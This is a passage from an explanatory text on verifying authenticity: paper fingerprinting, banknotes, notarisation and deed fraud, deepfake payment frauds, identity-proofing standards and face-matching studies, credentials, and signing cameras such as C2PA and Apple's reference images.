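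An object with such a random structure, easy to measure but impractical to copy, is called a physical unclonable function. The issuer enrols a sheet by measuring its structure and storing the result. Someone checking the sheet later measures it again and compares the new measurement with the stored one.

Buchanan, Cowburn and colleagues (2005), in *'Fingerprinting' documents and packaging*, identified individual sheets of paper using laser speckle, the grainy pattern that appears when laser light scatters from a rough surface. They moved a focused beam across the paper and recorded the reflected light from four angles. They could still recognise the sheets after crumpling, soaking and baking them. They estimated the chance that two sheets would be indistinguishable at less than 1 in 10⁷².

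Clarkson, Weyrich and colleagues (2009), in *Fingerprinting Blank Paper Using Commodity Scanners*, identified sheets of paper using only an ordinary desktop scanner. Its lamp lights the page from one side, so tiny slopes facing the lamp look brighter than those facing away. By scanning each sheet in several orientations, they separated the shape of the surface from marks on it, then reduced the result to a binary code. Toreini, Shahandashti and Hao (2017), in *Texture to the Rescue*, instead photographed light passing through the paper and reported no errors in their tests.

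To match two codes, a program counts the positions at which they differ. Codes from unrelated sheets differ at about half of them, and two scans of one sheet differ at far fewer. If a code has *n* independent bits and the program accepts up to *t* differences, the chance of accepting an unrelated sheet is:

P(false match) = 2⁻ⁿ × Σ C(*n*, *k*), for *k* from 0 to *t*

With 800 bits and a limit of one third, the chance of a false match is roughly 1 in 10²¹. This figure comes from a statistical model, and nobody can confirm it by counting mistakes. It is too low if neighbouring bits are related.

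An attacker has easier options than copying the fibres. Anyone who can change the database can register a forgery, and anyone who controls the scanner can submit a stored scan instead of a fresh one. The issuer can avoid a central database by printing a digitally signed copy of the code on the sheet, but people must then trust the issuer's key.

Because paper still matches its record after someone scribbles on it, an enrolled contract also matches after someone adds a sentence, so the issuer has to record the text as well. Enrolment doesn't help with existing documents like the Hine prints, because nobody measured the sheets when they were new.

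### Banknotes

Banknotes resist forgery on a much larger scale, without anyone having to enrol each note. A euro note combines cotton paper, a watermark and a security thread with raised printing and a hologram. Its paper contains no brighteners, so it stays dark under an ultraviolet lamp, while a fake printed on office paper glows. Shoppers can feel the print and tilt the hologram, while banks use machines to check features that people can't see.

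The European Central Bank counted about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes withdrawn from circulation in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes. That figure includes only detected fakes, and it also reflects police work and the threat of prison. Even so, a shopkeeper can start from odds of roughly 55,000 to 1 that a random note is genuine, though the odds are much worse for a stack of notes from a stranger in a car park.

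A central bank makes billions of nearly identical notes, publishes the features to look for and withdraws old designs. The buyer of a unique diary or a proof copy has few or no genuine examples to compare it with, and the explanation for anything odd about it often comes from the seller.

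## What a notarised original proves

In a notarial act, a notary certifies that an identified person signed or swore to a document in the notary's presence. Tests of paper and ink can't identify the signer. Notarisation matters most for deeds, the documents that transfer land, because a thief who gets a false deed notarised may be able to sell someone else's property.

### From appearance to journal entry

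US states make their own rules for notaries. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (2018)* is a model that they can adopt. Under it, an ordinary act on paper has six steps:

1. Appearance: the signer comes before the notary.
2. Identification: the notary knows the signer personally, examines a passport, driving licence or other government card, or takes the oath of a witness who knows the signer. Cards may have expired up to three years earlier. The Maine Legislature's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2023) has no such time limit.
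3. Willingness: the notary may refuse to go on if the signer seems confused or coerced.
4. Signature or oath: the signer signs, confirms an existing signature, or swears that a statement is true.
5. Certificate and seal: the notary fills in, signs and dates a certificate and stamps it with an official seal.
6. Journal entry: the notary records the time, the type of act, the signer's name and address, and the method of identification.

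The third step is weaker than it sounds, because the model law lets notaries refuse but does not require them to assess the signer's state of mind. Some states ask for more. The Rhode Island Secretary of State's *Identifying the 5 Main Notarial Acts* tells notaries to have signers confirm aloud that they are acting willingly and competently.

The model law makes the notary's journal optional, although it can expose a forgery. If a notary's name appears on a suspicious deed and the journal has no matching entry, the notary probably never saw the deed. *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025), written for the Virginia legislature, notes that Virginia requires journals only for electronic notarisation. California requires them for paper too, and signers of deeds must leave a thumbprint in the journal. The notary has nothing to compare the print with, but it can help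 police identify an impostor.

### What the notary certifies

| Act | What the person does | What the notary certifies | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Declares that the signature is theirs and that they signed for the stated purpose | Who made the declaration, and when | Whether the contents are true |
| Sworn statement, or affidavit | Swears or affirms that the statement is true | Who swore to it, and when | Whether they told the truth |
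| Certified copy | Presents an original for comparison | That the copy is complete and accurate | Whether the original is genuine |

The date on an acknowledgment may be later than the signature, because people can sign at home and then confirm the signature in front of the notary. A notary can properly certify an accurate copy of a forged letter, because the certification covers only the copy's accuracy. Notaries can also certify printouts of electronic records, but a certified printout of a generated picture would prove only that the paper matches the file.

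Notarisation gives limited protection against later changes. The certificate must be part of the document or securely attached to it, and the Uniform Law Commission notes that people commonly use staples. Someone could remove the staple and attach the certificate to different pages, though initialling every page makes this harder.

A correctly identified person can also sign something they don't understand. Jones and colleagues describe a disbarred New York lawyer accused of fraudulently obtaining about 40 properties from owners in financial trouble. The owners signed away their homes without realising it. Identity checks would not have protected them, because they were the real owners.

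Civil-law notaries, found in most of continental Europe and Latin America, are better placed to prevent this. They are trained lawyers who draft the deed, explain it to the parties and normally keep the signed original, giving the parties official copies. A forger who altered a copy would also have to change the original in the notary's archive. US notaries usually return the original to the signer, and the model law bars non-lawyer notaries from drafting legal documents or giving legal advice. An impostor with a good forged passport can still deceive a civil-law notary.

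### Why courts and foreign authorities accept the certificate

Someone who offers a document in court normally has to show that it is what they claim, for example by calling a witness who saw the signing. Rule 902 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for documents with a proper certificate of acknowledgment, because the notary has already identified the signer and recorded the result. These documents are self-authenticating, meaning the court can admit them without a further witness to their authenticity.

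According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code (2014), earlier cases and statutes had already exempted many kinds of documents from outside proof of authenticity. The comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* support another part of that state's Rule 902 because forgery is unlikely and proving authenticity each time would cause unjustified trouble and expense.

That reasoning works well for documents in general but less well for disputed ones. If one deed in 10,000 is forged, a court that accepts every deed will rarely be wrong. Among deeds that the supposed signers deny signing, the share of forgeries could be far higher. The rule allows for this, since opponents can still present evidence of forgery to the jury, as the legal treatise *§ 28.11 Self-Authenticating Documents* explains. They can also object to the document on other grounds.

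A recipient also has to know whether the notary is genuine. The model law treats a notary's signature and title as valid unless someone disproves them. For documents that cross borders, a 1961 Hague treaty provides a standard certificate called an apostille. A designated authority in the notary's country attaches the apostille, which names the official who signed, their office and the seal on the document. It also has a date and a number that the recipient can check with the issuer.

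Under the model law, a valid apostille from another treaty country is conclusive proof that the notary's signature is genuine and that the notary holds the stated office. It is not evidence of the signer's identity or honesty, so a deed signed by an impostor who fooled the notary can still receive a genuine apostille.

### Notarisation by video

The Uniform Law Commission once rejected appearance by live video on the grounds that video gave notaries too little opportunity to identify signers or judge their competence. In 2018 it added a section allowing remote notarisation. The drafters argued that electronic identity checks gave certainty "comparable to or better than what occurs in face-to-face notarization", but they cited no error rates for either method.

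A typical remote act works like this:

1. Credential analysis: software examines images of the signer's identity card for security features and signs of forgery.
2. Identity questions: the signer answers questions drawn from credit files and public records, such as a previous address.
3. Live video: the notary and signer see and hear each other while the signer confirms the document.
4. Recording: the notary or a service provider records the session and keeps the recording, for 10 years under the model law.
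5. Digital seal: the notary attaches an electronic certificate using technology that reveals later changes.

The model law requires at least two kinds of identity proofing unless the notary knows the signer or a suitable witness vouches for them. A facial scan can replace the identity questions or the ID card check. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (2021)* extended remote notarisation to documents signed in ink and to oaths.

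A criminal with the owner's stolen personal data can use it both to answer the identity questions and to fill in a forged driving licence, so the questions and the card check are not fully independent. If each check stops 90% of impostors, one in 100 would pass both if the checks were independent, but one in ten would pass if the same impostors could beat both. Jones and colleagues cite a journalist who quickly found the answers to his own identity questions on Google.

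The digital seal is harder to misuse than a rubber stamp. According to Jones and colleagues, forgers can easily buy a fake stamp or copy one from online property records, but they would need access to a notary's account to misuse the notary's digital certificate. However, some land records offices accept only paper, so a notary has to print the electronic deed and certify the printout, which no longer has a digital seal that software can check.

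### Impostors on screen and in person

Generated video has already appeared in remote notarisations. Brian Maughan described one example to the property news site Inman (2026). He is an executive at Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, which compensates buyers or lenders if a seller turns out not to own the property. In his example, two supposed sellers joined a video call with identity cards that had passed automated checks, and they knew the property well. When one stood up, the image distorted. An employee asked them to remove their glasses and put their hands in front of their faces, and the picture kept breaking up.

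Maughan's example is a composite of several similar transactions. JBizNews' *'An endless battle'* reports a specific case in which a fraudster tried to sell a vacant plot in Maryland for about $100,000, using AI to impersonate the owner on live video. The remote notarisation company Proof said its platform stopped the sale.

Both accounts come from companies that sell protection against fraud, and both describe failed attempts. A successful impersonation might stay hidden until the real owner tried to sell. The physical tests may become less useful as software gets better at handling hands and sudden movements.

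In-person notarisation has older weaknesses. The National Notary Association (2024) acknowledges that impostors have fooled notaries face to face in order to transfer property and rob estates. A notary who meets a stranger must judge whether the identity card is genuine and whether the stranger's face matches its small photograph, and can get either wrong.

Some notaries stamp documents without meeting the signer. About two-thirds of notary misconduct cases in Colorado involved an absent signer, according to an older figure cited by Jones and colleagues. A fraudster may ask a notary who is a friend or colleague to stamp a deed for a supposedly ill relative. A New York court, quoted in a notary law booklet from Broome County, warned that "the only security" for property titles was notaries' faithfulness in requiring signers to appear and properly establishing who they were.

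Other forgers avoid the notary by faking the seal. Inman also describes a deed that transferred a vacant property on paper without a sale. The title company's staff knew the notary named on it and phoned her, and she said the signature wasn't hers. The land records office had already accepted the deed. In Virginia, court clerks must record any document that appears complete, even if they suspect forgery, so recording a deed there does not confirm that it is genuine.

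Meeting in person makes it harder for an impostor to hide, because they must risk being recognised and may leave a thumbprint. A remote impostor can work from another country, and the recording may show only a fake face. But remote notarisation protects better against a careless notary, because the recording can reveal whether the notary followed the procedure, which a paper certificate can't.

### How common deed fraud is

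The available figures do not show which method is safer, because they don't separate frauds by type of notarisation. The *2025 Deed & Title Fraud Survey* (Christopherson, 2025) asked staff at US estate agents' associations whether they knew of a case of deed or title fraud in their state or area during the previous 12 months, and 63% did. Asked about the most recent case they knew of, 62% said the property was vacant land and 12% said it was an owner-occupied home.

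The survey had a 22% response rate and a margin of error of 9.7 percentage points, which imply roughly 80 to 100 respondents, though Christopherson doesn't give the number. People who knew of a fraud may also have been more likely to reply, and several could have had the same case in mind. The 63% measures awareness among association staff, not the share of sales that are fraudulent.

Industry figures cited by Jones and colleagues suggest that attempts to impersonate sellers are widespread. In 2023, 28% of title insurers saw at least one attempt, and 19% saw one in April 2024 alone. The study gives no sample sizes. Large insurers also handle far more sales than small ones, so these percentages can't be converted into a fraud rate per sale.

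Randall (2026), in *Real estate deed theft is surging*, puts property fraud losses at $275 million in 2025. Property fraud includes more than forged deeds, and the dollar total does not show how often a notary failed. Maughan told Inman that deed fraud affected only a very small percentage of the roughly four million US home sales the previous year. The risk is much higher when the plot is empty, the owner lives far away, and the seller wants a quick cash sale by video.

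### A photographer's sworn statement

Suppose a photographer swears before a notary that she photographed a flooded street in a certain town on 3 May. The notary checks her passport, hears her oath and completes the certificate. Anyone who doubts the picture now has an identified person to question, and she could be prosecuted for perjury if she knowingly lied. US federal law allows many written statements to be made under penalty of perjury without a notary, so the notary mainly establishes who made the statement.

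The oath is evidence for the picture only to the extent that liars are less willing to swear than honest photographers. If 90% of honest photographers and 30% of dishonest ones would swear, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises a 50% probability that the photographer is honest to 75%. The ratio would be lower if the photographer stood to gain a great deal or thought nobody could prove the lie. Nick Ut and Nguyen Thanh Nghe could each swear to having taken "The Terror of War", and a notary could properly certify both statements.

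A photographer's notarised statement has to identify the picture. An affidavit about "my photograph of the flood" could later accompany a different image, so she should attach a signed print or include the file's hash in the affidavit. This would tie her oath to one image, but the notary still would not know whether the street had flooded or whether she had photographed a screen. To check that, an investigator would need the neighbouring frames, local weather records or someone else who was in the street that day.

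## Checking identity in person

In early 2024 an employee authorised to make payments at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious at first, but Dezeen reports that he felt reassured because the others looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024), and discovered the fraud only when he checked with headquarters. Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised, MyJoyOnline reports.

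An impostor who comes in person has to look like the right person, and a mask must be convincing from every angle. Any identity card has to pass inspection when handled, tilted and viewed under an ultraviolet lamp, while a video call shows only a picture of the card. The impostor can also be arrested on the spot. Requiring people to appear in person also limits the scale of fraud, since nobody can visit hundreds of offices in a day.

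A meeting is not always necessary. The Arup employee could have phoned the finance chief on a number he already had before making the first transfer. That works between colleagues, but a bank or passport office meeting a stranger has no trusted number to call.

### Later frauds by video and voice

Prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men in November 2026 over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies around the world. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the group used AI-generated voices and faces to impersonate executives and lawyers. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an email from the indictment that asked a bank employee to join a secret deal. The email came with the name of a lawyer to call and a confidentiality agreement, which gave the employee a reason not to consult anyone.

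The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) says that police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and that extradition requests were pending. The charges are unproven.

A larger single loss began in February 2026, when criminals sent a WhatsApp message in the name of the chief executive of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and cloned the voice of a well-known business lawyer. They used no video. Fideuram, Intesa's private banking arm, sent about €95 million abroad, and €36 million was still missing in September, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Fideuram's chairman believed the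 request and told his finance department to arrange the transfers. The lawyer's voice may have seemed to confirm the message, but it was not independent evidence because both came from the criminals.

*Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three-quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of the victims had lost more than $1 million. The survey measures concern better than it measures the number of attacks, because suspected incidents may include false alarms and some successful frauds may have gone unnoticed.

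### When the US standard requires a meeting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rules for identity proofing, the procedure for establishing that a person is who they claim to be. Federal agencies use these rules for online services. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A, revision 4, 2025) defines three identity assurance levels (IALs). An agency chooses a level according to the harm an impostor could do.

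The rules grade identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee card can be fair evidence and a driving licence strong. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, carries digitally signed data that software can check. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets these conditions:

| Level | Where the check can happen | Evidence | Link between the applicant and the evidence |
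|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Online or on site, with or without a member of staff | One piece, which can be fair | A code sent to a confirmed address, a login or a face comparison, among other methods |
| IAL2 | Same as IAL1 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | A face comparison, a posted code or proof of control of a digital account or credential, depending on the evidence |
| IAL3 | On site, with a member of staff attending | Same as IAL2 | A comparison of the applicant's face or another biometric with the evidence or official records |

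Only Identity Assurance Level 3 requires an attended, on-site check. A staff member, called a proofing agent, attends either in the room or by video on a kiosk that the identity provider controls. The kiosk has built-in scanners and tamper protection, and the agent must be able to see everything the applicant does. Feeding generated video into the call is much harder on such a kiosk than on the applicant's own laptop.

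At IAL3 the provider has to:

1. Check that the documents are genuine.
2. Compare the applicant's details with an authoritative or credible source, or verify the issuer's digital signature on them.
3. Match the applicant to the strongest document. The standard's summary table says all documents, which conflicts with the detailed rules.
4. Take and keep a biometric sample, such as a facial image or fingerprint. An agent in the room must look for putty, glue or other artificial material.
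5. Issue the applicant's first login credential on site. If this happens in a separate session, the provider must compare a new biometric sample with the stored one.
6. Notify the applicant at a confirmed address, which could alert the real person if an impostor has used their name.

Even at IAL3, NIST doesn't require anyone to handle the document, because the provider can use a scanner or visual inspection instead. At IAL2, NIST relaxes a requirement when an agent is on site. The agent has to link the applicant only to the strongest document, while other kinds of session require a link to every document.

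### How well officials match faces

Checking a stranger against a photograph is harder than it seems. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Thirty-four students approached the officers' desks with numbered cards. An officer typed in the number, saw a photograph on a laptop and had ten seconds to decide whether it showed the student. The students could not see the screen, so their behaviour could not give away the answer.

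The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the valid ones. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.94 / 0.14, or about 6.7. If half of the applicants were genuine, 87% of those who passed would be genuine. If only one applicant in ten were genuine, that share would fall to about 43%.

Real impostors could be accepted more often than the students were. The valid photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to choose each false match from 17 people of the same sex. A criminal can look for a stolen passport whose owner resembles them, and change their hair to match. But the photographs were small, and a real officer can take longer than ten seconds.

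Experience made no measurable difference to the officers' accuracy, even though they had done the job for more than eight years on average. White and colleagues suggest this may be because officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Individual accuracy ranged from below 70% to 100% across the study's tests, so the researchers recommend choosing staff for their skill at matching faces.

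People are much better at recognising faces they know than unfamiliar ones, so colleagues can check each other's identity in person more reliably than a stranger can. At Arup, familiarity helped the criminals because the generated faces resembled people the employee knew. To do the same in person, they would have needed a convincing double for each person they impersonated.

### Masks and morphed photographs

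Realistic silicone masks can defeat a visual check. *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) describes a young man who wore one to impersonate an elderly passport holder. He passed several checks at Hong Kong airport and boarded a flight to Canada. He took off the mask during the flight, and another passenger alerted the crew.

The researchers then asked 54 visitors to London's Science Museum to check the passport of a masked man sitting two metres away. Only 13% mentioned a mask when asked if there was any other reason to stop him. When a questionnaire suggested he might be disguised, 11% of the rest said he was. Even after reading about mask fraud, 10% said he was not wearing a mask.

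When the passport showed a different, real person, 8% of visitors accepted the masked man as its owner. Roughly half the visitors saw this version, so that is only about two people. The experiment also used untrained visitors and a single mask. It shows that a mask can escape notice at close range, but it gives a poor estimate of how often one would get past border staff. Having an officer touch a traveller's cheek, with permission, would be a more demanding test than looking.

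Masks can also deceive people on video calls. Robertson and colleagues cite criminals who used one to impersonate a French minister and defrauded businesses of €80 million.

A face morph blends two people's portraits into one, which may let both use the same passport. One of them applies with the morph, so the passport is genuine and its paper, chip and watermark pass every test.

In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) had 47 students approach 1,410 people on a university campus with a small photograph and ask whether it showed the student. People accepted 83% of true photographs, 49% of morphs and 16% of photographs of somebody else. Only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph cited signs of computer manipulation as a reason to reject it. After reading tips on spotting morphs, people identified 64% of them but also called 36% of the true photographs morphs. In a separate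 experiment, practice with feedback did not improve performance.

Software detects morphs more consistently when it can compare a suspect photograph with a trustworthy live picture. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) explains that programs that examine the photograph alone often fail on unfamiliar types of morph. Nobody knows how common morphed passports are, and the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

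The best protection is to control how the photograph is taken. If passport staff photograph every applicant in the office, applicants cannot submit a morphed picture. Appearing in person is therefore especially valuable when a document is issued, because later checks depend on the picture it contains.

### How remote systems compare

Remote identity systems generally check an image of the identity document, compare a selfie with the portrait on the document, and look for signs that the camera is pointed at a mask, photograph or screen instead of a live face (*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, 2026). The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for all three tasks.

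Document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents. One accepted 13.8% of them, and another accepted over 10% while also rejecting more than 97% of genuine documents.

Systems that check for a live face had mixed results in tests. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 systems that required no action from the user met the threshold for stopping attacks, missing 1.7% of them. Three of the six systems that asked users to do something, such as turn their head, met the threshold, and one of these stopped every attack.

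Face matching was much better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds. Impostors similar in age, sex and ethnicity to the people they impersonated raised the median system's false-match rate elevenfold, but one company reported only 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts.

| Check | Genuine cases that pass | False cases that pass | Ratio |
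|---|---|---|---|
| Passport officers, live person and photograph (White and colleagues) | 94% | 14% | 6.7 |
| People on campus, somebody else's photograph (Kramer and colleagues) | 83% | 16% | 5.2 |
| People on campus, morph (Kramer and colleagues) | 83% | 49% | 1.7 |
| Remote document check with the fewest false rejections (Biometric Update) | 99.4% | 13.8% | 7.2 |
| Best live-face test without user action (Biometric Update) | Over 99.5% | 1.7% | About 59 |
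| Selfie matching, similar impostors, one company's figures (Biometric Update) | Over 99.3% | 0.02% | About 5,000 |

The tests used different impostors and forgeries, so these ratios are only roughly comparable. The ratio of 5,000 also applies only to impostors using their own faces. A deepfake made from the victim's portrait is designed to match, so the system has to detect that no live person is there. Tests with objects held up to a camera do not measure attacks that bypass the camera and feed in generated video, so NIST requires separate protection against those attacks in video sessions.

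These results support having an official check identity in person with the help of face-comparison software. The software compares faces more accurately than most officials, but the official can handle the card and see whether the face belongs to a living person.

### Using one meeting to secure later contact

People who meet once can agree on a secret code word, which is the simplest way to recognise each other later. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to choose one to protect against cloned voices. Two words picked at random from a list of 2,000 give four million combinations, so an impostor with three guesses has less than one chance in a million.

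A code word no longer proves identity once an impostor hears it. The person receiving a suspicious call should ask for the word and never say it first, and both people should replace it after use. For a large payment, a list of single-use words is safer. Shared memories can also work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a Ferrari executive stopped an impersonator of the company's chief executive by asking the caller to name a book the real chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. A memory offers less protection if it appears in someone's email or social media posts.

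Cryptographic keys avoid the need to reveal a secret. A messaging app creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which it gives to contacts. If an attacker substitutes their own public key during the exchange, they can sit between two people and read or alter their messages. Comparing keys face to face prevents this:

1. Each phone displays a fingerprint, a short code computed from the public keys.
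2. The two people read out the codes or scan each other's screens.
3. If the codes match, they know that nobody substituted a key.
4. The app warns them if a key changes later. A new phone can cause this, so they need to check again.

The Signal app calls this code a safety number. A match links later messages to a particular device, but a thief with the unlocked phone can still send messages from it. Comparing codes would have protected the Arup employee only if the company had also required payment instructions to come through the verified channel.

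Key-signing gatherings extend this protection to people who have never met. Participants check one another's identity documents and printed key fingerprints, and later add their digital signatures to the keys they accept. If Alice signs Bob's key, Carol can accept it without meeting Bob, as long as she trusts Alice to have checked properly. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, uses such signatures when it admits developers.

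Trust weakens with each signer in a chain. If each signer has a 90% chance of having checked properly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that three in a row did so is 0.9³, or about 73%. Signers can also accept unreliable documents. At a Debian gathering in 2006, the developer Martin Krafft showed an identity card from the Transnational Republic, which is not a recognised state, and some participants accepted it.

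### One account for each person

A website may want to check that each account belongs to a different real person without needing anyone's name. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose that trusted issuers give each person at most one credential. Holders could use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Requiring people to enrol in person would make it harder for one operator to register thousands of invented people.

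Ford and Strauss proposed a method in 2008 that needs no identity documents. Everyone in the scheme attends a "pseudonym party" at the same time, in one or more places. Organisers close the doors and give each person one token on the way out. A person can't be in two places at once, so they can't honestly collect two tokens. Dishonest organisers could still hand out extras, and anyone who is ill or working that day misses out.

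World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb and checks whether they have enrolled before. This needs far greater accuracy than matching one face to one passport. If the chance of falsely matching two people is *f* and *N* people have already enrolled, the chance of wrongly turning away a new person is:

P(false rejection) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

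A false-match rate of one in 10,000 is acceptable for many selfie checks, but at that rate a newcomer checked against a database of a million people would falsely match about 100 of them and almost certainly be turned away. With a rate of one in a billion and ten million people enrolled, a newcomer would have about a 1% chance of a false match.

No enrolment method stops people from selling or lending their credentials. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that a black market in World credentials had appeared in China. Frequent re-enrolment would make trading harder, but it would also require more travel and more trust in whoever holds the biometric data. Even people who keep their credentials to themselves can let software write every post, so a credential can limit the number of accounts but doesn't show who wrote a message.

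### The return to face-to-face checks

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Google, Cisco and McKinsey had reintroduced some in-person job interviews. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained the change mainly as a way to test candidates' basic skills, so it is only partly a response to false identities. In a survey of 3,000 candidates by the research firm Gartner that year, 6% admitted to impersonating another candidate in an interview or having someone impersonate them.

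Video interviews have also let in impostors with more serious aims. KnowBe4, a US security training company, disclosed in 2024 that it had interviewed a software engineer four times by video before discovering that he was a North Korean using a stolen identity. US prosecutors said in June 2025 that North Korean workers had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies, with help from accomplices who kept the company laptops in US homes. An interview in an office would have forced the workers to travel or send a stand-in, and colleagues might later have noticed that the person doing the job was not the person interviewed.

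There is much less evidence of a similar return at banks. A branch visit makes most sense for rare, large or irreversible transactions, where the possible loss justifies the delay. Visiting the chief executive's office would have cost almost nothing compared with Fideuram's payment.

A visit can be a much greater burden for individuals. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that people who could not verify their identity online would have to visit an office for many services they had been getting by phone. An internal memo published by the newsletter Popular Information estimated that this would bring in another 75,000 to 85,000 visitors a week. Many of the people affected were old or disabled, and some lived far from an office. After protests, the agency continued to accept benefit claims by phone and required visits only from people whose claims it flagged as suspicious.

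Remote checks also exclude people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five products for the US government. Biometric Update reports that one product wrongly rejected about 53% of users, two performed poorly for at least one demographic group, and only two treated all groups equitably. People whom the software repeatedly rejects may prefer to visit an office if there is one nearby.

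People without papers struggle with both methods. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. NIST allows trained staff, called trusted referees, to help applicants who cannot meet the usual requirements. A reference who knows the applicant can also vouch for them. At IAL2, a provider can mail a confirmation code to an applicant who lacks suitable technology or whose face check fails. NIST considers this a reasonable deterrent to mass fraud but warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter.

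## Cameras that sign their pictures

A signing camera attaches a digital signature to each picture. Anyone with suitable software can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the scene was real. The signature can be checked on any exact copy of the file, whereas an examiner needs the original film to test a negative properly.

### A signature worked by hand

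Suppose a camera takes a photograph with only four pixels, whose brightness values are 12, 200, 31 and 58. It signs the picture with RSA, a common signature method, using absurdly small numbers:

1. Hash: the camera adds the values to get 301, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4.
2. Signature: the camera's private key is 7, so it raises the hash to the seventh power. It divides the result, 16,384, by 33 and stores the remainder, 16, with the picture.
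3. Check: the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33. A reader cubes the signature to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The reader also hashes the picture and gets 4, so the two agree.

If someone brightens the last pixel from 58 to 90, the hash becomes 3 and the check fails.

A forger could swap two pixels without changing this toy hash, because the sum would stay the same. Real cameras use hashes for which nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. A typical code has 256 binary digits, which allow about 10⁷⁷ values. The toy key is just as weak as the toy hash, because anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11. They can then subtract 1 from each factor, multiply 2 by 10 to get 20, and find the private key, 7, by looking for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. In RSA-3072, a version in current use, the number to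 split has about 925 digits.

The reader still doesn't know whose key it is, so the manufacturer issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to one of its cameras, and signs the certificate with its own key. Checking software has a list of the manufacturers and other issuers it accepts. This list is the trust anchor, and someone has to decide which issuers to include.

If a thief extracts a camera's private key, the manufacturer can revoke the camera's certificate by publishing a notice that the certificate should no longer be trusted. Signatures made with the stolen key still pass the mathematical check after revocation, so the notice protects only people whose software checks for it.

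### From the camera to the reader

Content Credentials put these pieces together in a standard format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard. A news photograph might pass through it as follows:

1. Capture: the camera writes a manifest, a block of data with details such as the camera model and a hash of the picture. It signs the manifest and puts it in the file.
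2. Edit: the photographer crops and brightens the picture, so the first hash no longer matches. The editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the changes, includes the first manifest as the source, and signs with its own key.
3. Viewing: the reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and certificates, and displays the history.

In an explainer on Content Credentials, C2PA (2025) distinguishes a valid credential from a trusted one. A valid credential is trusted if its signer is also on a known trust list. The difference matters because a forger can create a new key, sign a generated picture and enter any camera model in the manifest. The signature would match, but the software should report that it doesn't recognise the signer.

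The edit history is only as reliable as the programs that wrote it. If a compromised program replaces the sky but records only a crop, the signature protects that false record just as it would a true one. A reader could discover the change by comparing the picture with the camera's original file, but the photographer may not have published that file.

C2PA describes its system as "not a cure-all for misinformation". Missing credentials are weak evidence of forgery. Suppose that 5% of genuine news pictures and 0.1% of forgeries have trusted camera credentials. Finding credentials then gives a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of authenticity, while their absence gives a ratio of 0.95, which lowers a 50% probability of authenticity only to about 49%.

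### Apple's digital negative

In September 2026 Apple introduced a different system, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) objects that earlier systems sign a picture only after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the phone's operating system, or feeds false data into the connection from the sensor, could get a fake signed. Its system therefore creates the first signature inside the sensor.

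1. Manufacture: each sensor generates its own pair of keys on the factory line and never releases the private one. Apple certifies the public key. A factory record links the sensor to the phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.
2. Capture: when the owner selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a special state. It signs the raw pixel values immediately after capture, and its own firmware can't change them.
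3. Other data: the sensor signs the settings it produces together with the pixels. The Secure Enclave signs values that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length and digital zoom. The phone also obtains secure limits on when the picture was taken.
4. Storage: the phone keeps all this as a "digital negative" beside the ordinary photograph. The owner can leave it there indefinitely or pass it on undeveloped.
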